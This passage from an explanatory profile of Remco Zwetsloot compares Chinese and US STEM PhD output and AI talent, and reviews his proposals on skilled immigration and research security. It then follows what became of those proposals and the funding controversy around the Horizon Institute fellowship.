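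The job market may be another motive. The title of Times Higher Education's *China's PhD expansion 'delays' graduate employment challenges* suggests that doctoral places postpone the search for work. China had 612,500 doctoral students in 2023 and 753,600 in 2025. If some of them enrolled because they could not find jobs, the growth is weaker evidence of the country's demand for researchers.

### Foreign students and the three-to-one ratio

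In the brief's most quoted comparison, China would produce more than three times as many STEM PhDs as the United States in 2025 if the US count left out international students. International students earned about 42 percent of US STEM PhDs in the 2010s. Without them, the forecast is 23,256 domestic graduates in the United States, against 77,179 graduates in China.

This comparison counts only domestic graduates in the United States but all graduates in China. Correcting for that makes little difference. International students made up about 7 percent of China's doctoral enrolment in 2018, and reducing the Chinese forecast by that share leaves about 71,800 graduates, still 3.1 times the American number.

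The ratio is a fair measure of how many of their own people each country trains, but a misleading measure of how many researchers each country gains, because most international graduates of US universities stay. If three-quarters of them stay, the United States would keep about 35,800 of its projected 2025 PhD graduates, and the ratio would fall to around 2.2 to 1. Many of those who stay are Chinese. In 2021, Chinese citizens on temporary visas earned 5,600 of the 41,000 US research doctorates in science and engineering, or about one in seven.

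China attracts far fewer foreign students than the United States. It hosted about 201,000 international students at all levels in 2023, down from 225,000 in 2020, while the United States hosted 957,000. Zwetsloot told Axios that attracting and keeping foreign talent was the one American advantage China did not seem able to copy easily.

### How good are Chinese PhDs?

A larger number of graduates matters less if the extra ones are poorly trained. Zwetsloot and colleagues looked first at where people had studied. China's most elite group of universities, "Double First Class", had 42 members, of which 36 ranked in the world's top 500 and 21 in the top 200 in the 2020 Shanghai ranking. Class A, the group's upper tier, also had 36 universities and produced about 45 percent of China's PhDs. Around 80 percent of the country's PhDs came from institutions run by central government ministries and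 agencies, which the brief treats as better than local or private ones. These shares cover all subjects because no figures exist for STEM alone.

The brief concludes that much of the growth came from high-quality universities. Centrally run institutions did account for about 65 percent of the increase in new PhD students between 2015 and 2019, but there are around 300 of them, and they vary widely. The number of PhD graduates from the Class A universities, China's best, rose much more slowly than the total. These universities supplied only about 2,100 of the 8,800 additional graduates over those years, or roughly a quarter, and their share of all graduates fell from 46 to 43 percent.

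University rankings also reflect professors' research more than teaching quality, so the brief turns to employment. A 2019 Peking University study found that about two-thirds of PhD graduates in China's private sector had jobs that did not involve research and development. A recruitment firm found that 11 percent of the 2020 PhD class were still looking for work around graduation, compared with 28 percent of graduating undergraduates. PhD graduates might end up outside research because their training was poor, or because Chinese companies did not yet have enough research jobs. Zwetsloot and colleagues could not tell which, and they noted that fewer than half of American PhDs work in research and development either. The Chinese figure is not directly comparable with the American one because it leaves out universities and government laboratories, where research jobs are most common.

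Publications give more recent evidence. The National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* reports that researchers in China wrote 31 percent of the world's science and engineering papers in 2024, and researchers in the United States wrote 12 percent. However, American papers were more likely to be among the most cited in several fields in 2022, including computer science. Citations are only indirect evidence about a country's PhD programmes because they reflect the work of everyone in its laboratories, many of whom trained elsewhere.

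### PhD counts and strength in AI

Most STEM PhDs have nothing to do with AI. The closest official comparison combines engineering and computer science, because China does not report computing separately. China awarded 30,000 of these doctorates in 2022, and the United States awarded 15,000 in 2023. Temporary visa holders earned 61 percent of US doctorates in computer science and 54 percent in engineering in 2024. Nobody can tell from these totals how many of the Chinese engineers work on machine learning.

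Annual counts also exaggerate the difference between the two workforces. A PhD graduate may work for 35 years, and as recently as 2000 the United States was producing twice as many STEM PhDs as China. China's lead among younger researchers is therefore larger than its lead in the workforce as a whole, and recent graduates will take decades to replace older ones.

Researchers also need funding and employers. China and the United States each spent about $1 trillion on research and development in 2024, after adjusting for prices, although China had far more new PhDs to employ. American companies received 60 percent of the world's venture capital that year and Chinese companies 12 percent. Inventors in China still obtained the most international AI patents, despite the shortage of private investment.

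The Hoover Institution's study of DeepSeek is better evidence about AI than any national total, because it covers people who built a leading system. Over half of DeepSeek's authors had no foreign experience, so Chinese universities can evidently train researchers at that level without help from American ones. But China probably awarded more than 200 STEM PhDs in 2025 for every DeepSeek author. A company like DeepSeek needs a few hundred very capable researchers, and China could have trained that many long before it passed the United States in PhD output.

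## What did Zwetsloot recommend to the US government, and what came after CSET?

Zwetsloot mainly recommended that the United States make it easier for foreign scientists and engineers to stay. He argued for this most fully in *Winning the Tech Talent Competition* (Zwetsloot, 2021), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He noted there that the Soviet Union had roughly as many people as the United States, so during the Cold War Washington could compete by educating more Americans. China is far larger, and its universities have improved. Even counting only universities in the world's top 500, he estimated that China awarded 26,500 STEM PhDs in 2019 and the United States 22,000.

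The United States had the advantage that people from other countries wanted to move there. Zwetsloot relied on a 2012 survey of scientists in general by the journal *Nature* and a 2019 survey of leading AI researchers. In both, nearly 60 percent of scientists abroad were open to moving to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Most of the *Nature* respondents expected China to have the greatest scientific impact by 2020, but 93 percent named its authoritarian politics and restricted freedom as a barrier to moving there.

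*Nature* asked whether people would consider moving, while the AI survey counted the countries to which respondents thought they had more than a 25 percent chance of moving within three years. These answers are weak evidence of how many people would actually move, but the gap between the two countries is too large for the difference in wording to explain. Both surveys also predate the 2025 visa restrictions.

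### The immigration proposals

CSET's 2019 report on AI graduates had already listed most of the reforms Zwetsloot wanted. It first addressed OPT, which more than a million STEM graduates have used since 2004. The programme is based on a regulation, so a president can try to withdraw it and opponents can challenge it in court. CSET proposed that Congress write OPT into law or create another statutory path from study to work. Intel said that without OPT it could hire only 30 percent of the highly skilled graduates it was then hiring.

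Most work visas also require an employer to sponsor the applicant, which is a problem for graduates who want to start companies. The report proposed an entrepreneur visa and noted that nearly two dozen countries had recently launched one. In the CSIS paper, Zwetsloot added that more than half of 91 recent American start-ups worth at least $1 billion had immigrant founders. Those companies were started under the existing rules, so the figure doesn't show how many more a new visa would produce.

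Zwetsloot considered the green card caps the main bottleneck. The government can issue 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, and about half go to workers' spouses and children. By 2020 the backlog exceeded 1.2 million people. The 2019 report cited a projected wait of around 50 years for an Indian AI PhD graduate, and the 2021 paper cited 84 years for an Indian with a STEM PhD. With projected waits that long, a new applicant has little hope of reaching the front of the queue.

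He preferred to exempt people with advanced STEM degrees from the caps but still require an employer to sponsor them. He thought this was safer than granting a green card with every diploma, which could encourage low-quality universities to sell degrees as a route to residency.

The size of the exemption depends heavily on whether it includes master's graduates. Zwetsloot estimated that there were around 20,000 international PhD graduates and 100,000 master's graduates a year, although the degree data in his work imply about 14,000 and 75,000. Exempting only PhD graduates would be a modest change. If master's graduates were included and most of them applied, the number of workers getting green cards each year could roughly double.

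Some of his other options did not need Congress. The government could explain more clearly who qualifies for the O-1, an uncapped visa for people of extraordinary ability. It could also grant more "national interest waivers", which let some green card applicants skip the employer's search for an American candidate. Finally, it could update the Labor Department's list of shortage occupations, which contained only nurses and physical therapists.

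### Do foreign graduates displace Americans?

Zwetsloot disputed the claim that foreign graduates take university places and jobs that would otherwise go to Americans. He said most economic studies find neutral or positive effects on the employment and wages of American workers. International students can also increase the number of places for Americans, because their fees help universities expand. When American physics departments received fewer foreign applications, they shrank their PhD programmes instead of admitting more Americans.

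CSET slides on foreign-born talent cite two further studies. Peri and colleagues (2015) found that foreign STEM workers raised the wages of native workers, especially those with degrees. Moser and San (2020) found that the immigration quotas of the 1920s caused a large and lasting fall in invention by American scientists, who presumably lost colleagues they could have learned from.

However, the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012) found that American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians in the same specialities began arriving after 1991. The newcomers competed with them for academic posts, whose number could not grow quickly. AI companies can expand much faster, which makes displacement less likely there. But the number of American graduate students in AI-related fields had not risen since 1990, which could mean that foreign students crowded them out or that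 too few Americans applied.

Zwetsloot accepted that even small amounts of displacement mattered. He suggested giving priority to occupations with measured shortages and raising H-1B fees to pay for training Americans. The fees brought in $350 million for this purpose in fiscal 2019, at rates that had not changed since 2004. Adjusting them for inflation would have added about 30 percent.

### The dispute over Chinese students

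Supporters of keeping Chinese students out of some subjects cite security. In April 2020, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, said it was a scandal that the United States had trained so many of the Chinese Communist Party's brightest minds. He said they went home to compete for American jobs, take American business and eventually steal American property. He was willing to let them study Shakespeare or the Federalist Papers in the United States, but not quantum computing or AI. Cotton and Senator Marsha Blackburn then introduced a bill to deny Chinese citizens visas for graduate study in STEM.

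People can hold this view without believing that most Chinese students are spies. US officials worry about "nontraditional collectors", students and scientists who pass on technology, sometimes without realising it. Chinese law obliges citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, so a student with no bad intentions could come under pressure after the visa interview, when it is too late to screen them out. The concern remains current. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) cites a September 2025 report by the House select committee on China, *Fox in the Henhouse*, on the Pentagon's failures to protect research it funds.

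Zwetsloot and his CSET colleague Zachary Arnold answered in *Chinese Students Are Not a Fifth Column*, an April 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Most Chinese graduates in these fields stay in the United States, so a ban would return people whom China has struggled to win back. In support, the essay quotes a state-run Chinese consulting firm, which wrote that US immigration restrictions "have provided China opportunities to bolster its ranks of high-end talent", and a deputy editor of the government newspaper *China Daily USA*, who said that more employment-based immigration to the United States would be a huge challenge for China.

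This is a good answer to Cotton's claim that the students go home, but a weaker one on theft, because someone can live in California for decades and still send files to Beijing, and a few people could do serious damage. The disagreement is largely about whether the government can identify those few. If it can, it gains by admitting the rest. Otherwise, it has to weigh thousands of useful researchers against a small number of thefts whose harm nobody has measured well.

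Zwetsloot's own security proposals were meant to improve the odds of identifying them:

- **Work with allies.** The main alternatives for Chinese students, including Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan, are US allies. If only the United States closed its laboratories, the students could learn much the same things there.
- **Read public sources.** US prosecutors had built several cases partly on material such as online photographs of Chinese scientists in military uniform. One expert estimated that China had about 100,000 analysts reading open scientific and technical sources, compared with perhaps 100 in the US government.
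- **Require disclosure.** The 2019 report suggested a law on foreign talent recruitment modelled on the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which makes people who work for foreign governments register.
- **Collect better data.** The report wanted the government to track master's graduates too, not only PhDs.

In 2021 he added a recommendation for an independent clearinghouse where universities and companies could share warnings without fear of punishment. The government's checks covered only federally funded research, about a fifth of the total. He also wanted the government to apply Presidential Proclamation 10043 more narrowly. This May 2020 order bars graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion". It left key terms undefined, and some people feared that officials could treat it as a ban on nearly all Chinese students.

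### What became of the proposals

Congress rejected even a small version of the green card reform. Representatives Jim Langevin, a Democrat, and Elise Stefanik, a Republican, proposed 100 visas a year, rising to 500, for people in defence-related technology. The House added this to its defence bill for the 2021 fiscal year, but Congress left it out of the final law.

A larger attempt followed in February 2022, when the House passed the America COMPETES Act. It would have exempted STEM PhD graduates from the green card caps and created an entrepreneur visa. The Senate had passed neither measure, and Chuck Grassley, the senior Republican on its Judiciary Committee, opposed adding immigration to the bill. Congress dropped both from the final CHIPS and Science Act that August. In 2021, Zwetsloot had written about an emerging bipartisan consensus, but his examples came mainly from people in defence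 and technology, who do not control immigration law.

He had more success with options that did not need Congress. In January 2022, the Biden administration added 22 fields to the list that qualifies graduates for the longer period of OPT. It also issued guidance on how STEM specialists could obtain O-1 visas and national interest waivers. The CSIS paper had recommended such guidance but credited the idea to other immigration experts, so it is unclear how much his version contributed.

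The clearinghouse also has a close counterpart in the SECURE Center, which the National Science Foundation launched in 2024. The CHIPS and Science Act had required the foundation to set up an independent organisation for sharing information on research security.

OPT survived its main court challenge when a federal appeals court upheld the programme in 2022 and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. But a president could still change the regulation. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Joseph Edlow, Donald Trump's nominee to run the immigration agency, said he wanted to end work permits for foreign students who have finished their studies.

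In September 2025, Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B petition for a worker outside the country. Zwetsloot had proposed a fee increase small enough for employers to absorb, with the proceeds going to training, whereas $100,000 is enough to stop many petitions. The immigration agency said in October 2025 that the payment did not apply to people who switch from a student visa to an H-1B while in the United States, so the order does more to prevent recruitment from abroad than to drive out new graduates. Universities must make the payment even though they are exempt from the H-1B cap.

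A December 2025 rule affects new graduates more, because it gives workers at higher wage levels more chances in the H-1B lottery. Wage levels depend partly on experience, so people in their first job will often have fewer chances. Zwetsloot had also wanted to favour workers in high demand, but to identify them by occupation and evidence of shortages.

Policy on student visas has been less consistent. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields, but in August Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. A travel ban in June stopped most new student visas for Iranians, who had one of the highest stay rates in the 2019 report. The government also proposed limiting student stays to four years at a time, shorter than many PhDs.

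The proposals have changed little. IFP's *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) made 11 recommendations for recruiting AI talent, again citing long waits and the needs of entrepreneurs. Oschinski (2025) told a federal consultation on AI that barriers to immigration had increased, and cited the stay-rate research as evidence of what the country could lose.

CSET projected about 16,700 international STEM PhD graduates for 2025. As a rough estimate, if that number fell by a third and three-quarters of the missing graduates would have stayed, the United States would lose about 4,200 researchers a year. It would need 18 percent more American PhD graduates to replace them. With a similar fall among master's graduates, half of whom stay, it would lose another 12,500 people a year.

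### The Horizon Institute for Public Service

In 2022, Zwetsloot left CSET and co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The Org's career profile, *Remco Zwetsloot*, also lists an adjunct fellowship at CSIS since 2021 and an Oxford doctorate in international relations. fundsforNGOs names him and Joan Gass as Horizon's co-executive directors.

Horizon trains specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies, helps them find a host in Washington, and pays them for one or two years. Hosts include executive agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, according to Rutgers's advertisement for the 2027 fellowship. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives a salary range of $78,000 to more than $190,000 and reports over 100 current and former fellows. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written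 when there were just over 50 fellows, reports that everyone who had finished the fellowship was still in policy or public service. This shows that Horizon can start careers in government, but not whether it has improved policy.

Horizon's first $2.9 million came from Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants from 2022 to 2024, based on tax filings. The largest was $11.8 million from Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave $6.5 million, but it passes on money from other donors, so the filings do not show the original source.

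These ties drew criticism in October 2023. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Horizon fellows worked for several senators who were writing AI legislation. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared Open Philanthropy's network would shift attention from present harms, such as bias, to speculative ones. She also thought licensing advanced AI would protect large companies, including Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on issues in which their funder had a stake.

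Zwetsloot replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", did not select for belief in long-term AI risks, and did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. He did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Politico also found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also said there that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

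In July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz asked four agencies about AI staff whose salaries came from outside the government. One of the letters, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), cites the Politico article. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later covered export controls on AI chips. According to the Examiner, Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow and then introduced a bill to give American customers priority for advanced chips. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill.

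Horizon told the newspaper that it takes no policy positions and that host organisations decide what fellows do. The newspaper counted nine fellows who had worked for Republicans in Congress and six who had worked for Democrats. That is good evidence against party bias, but Stretton's objection was about donors, who can have the same interest in both parties' bills. Neither article shows a fellow changing a bill on a funder's behalf. Zwetsloot told Politico that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, and that he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary.
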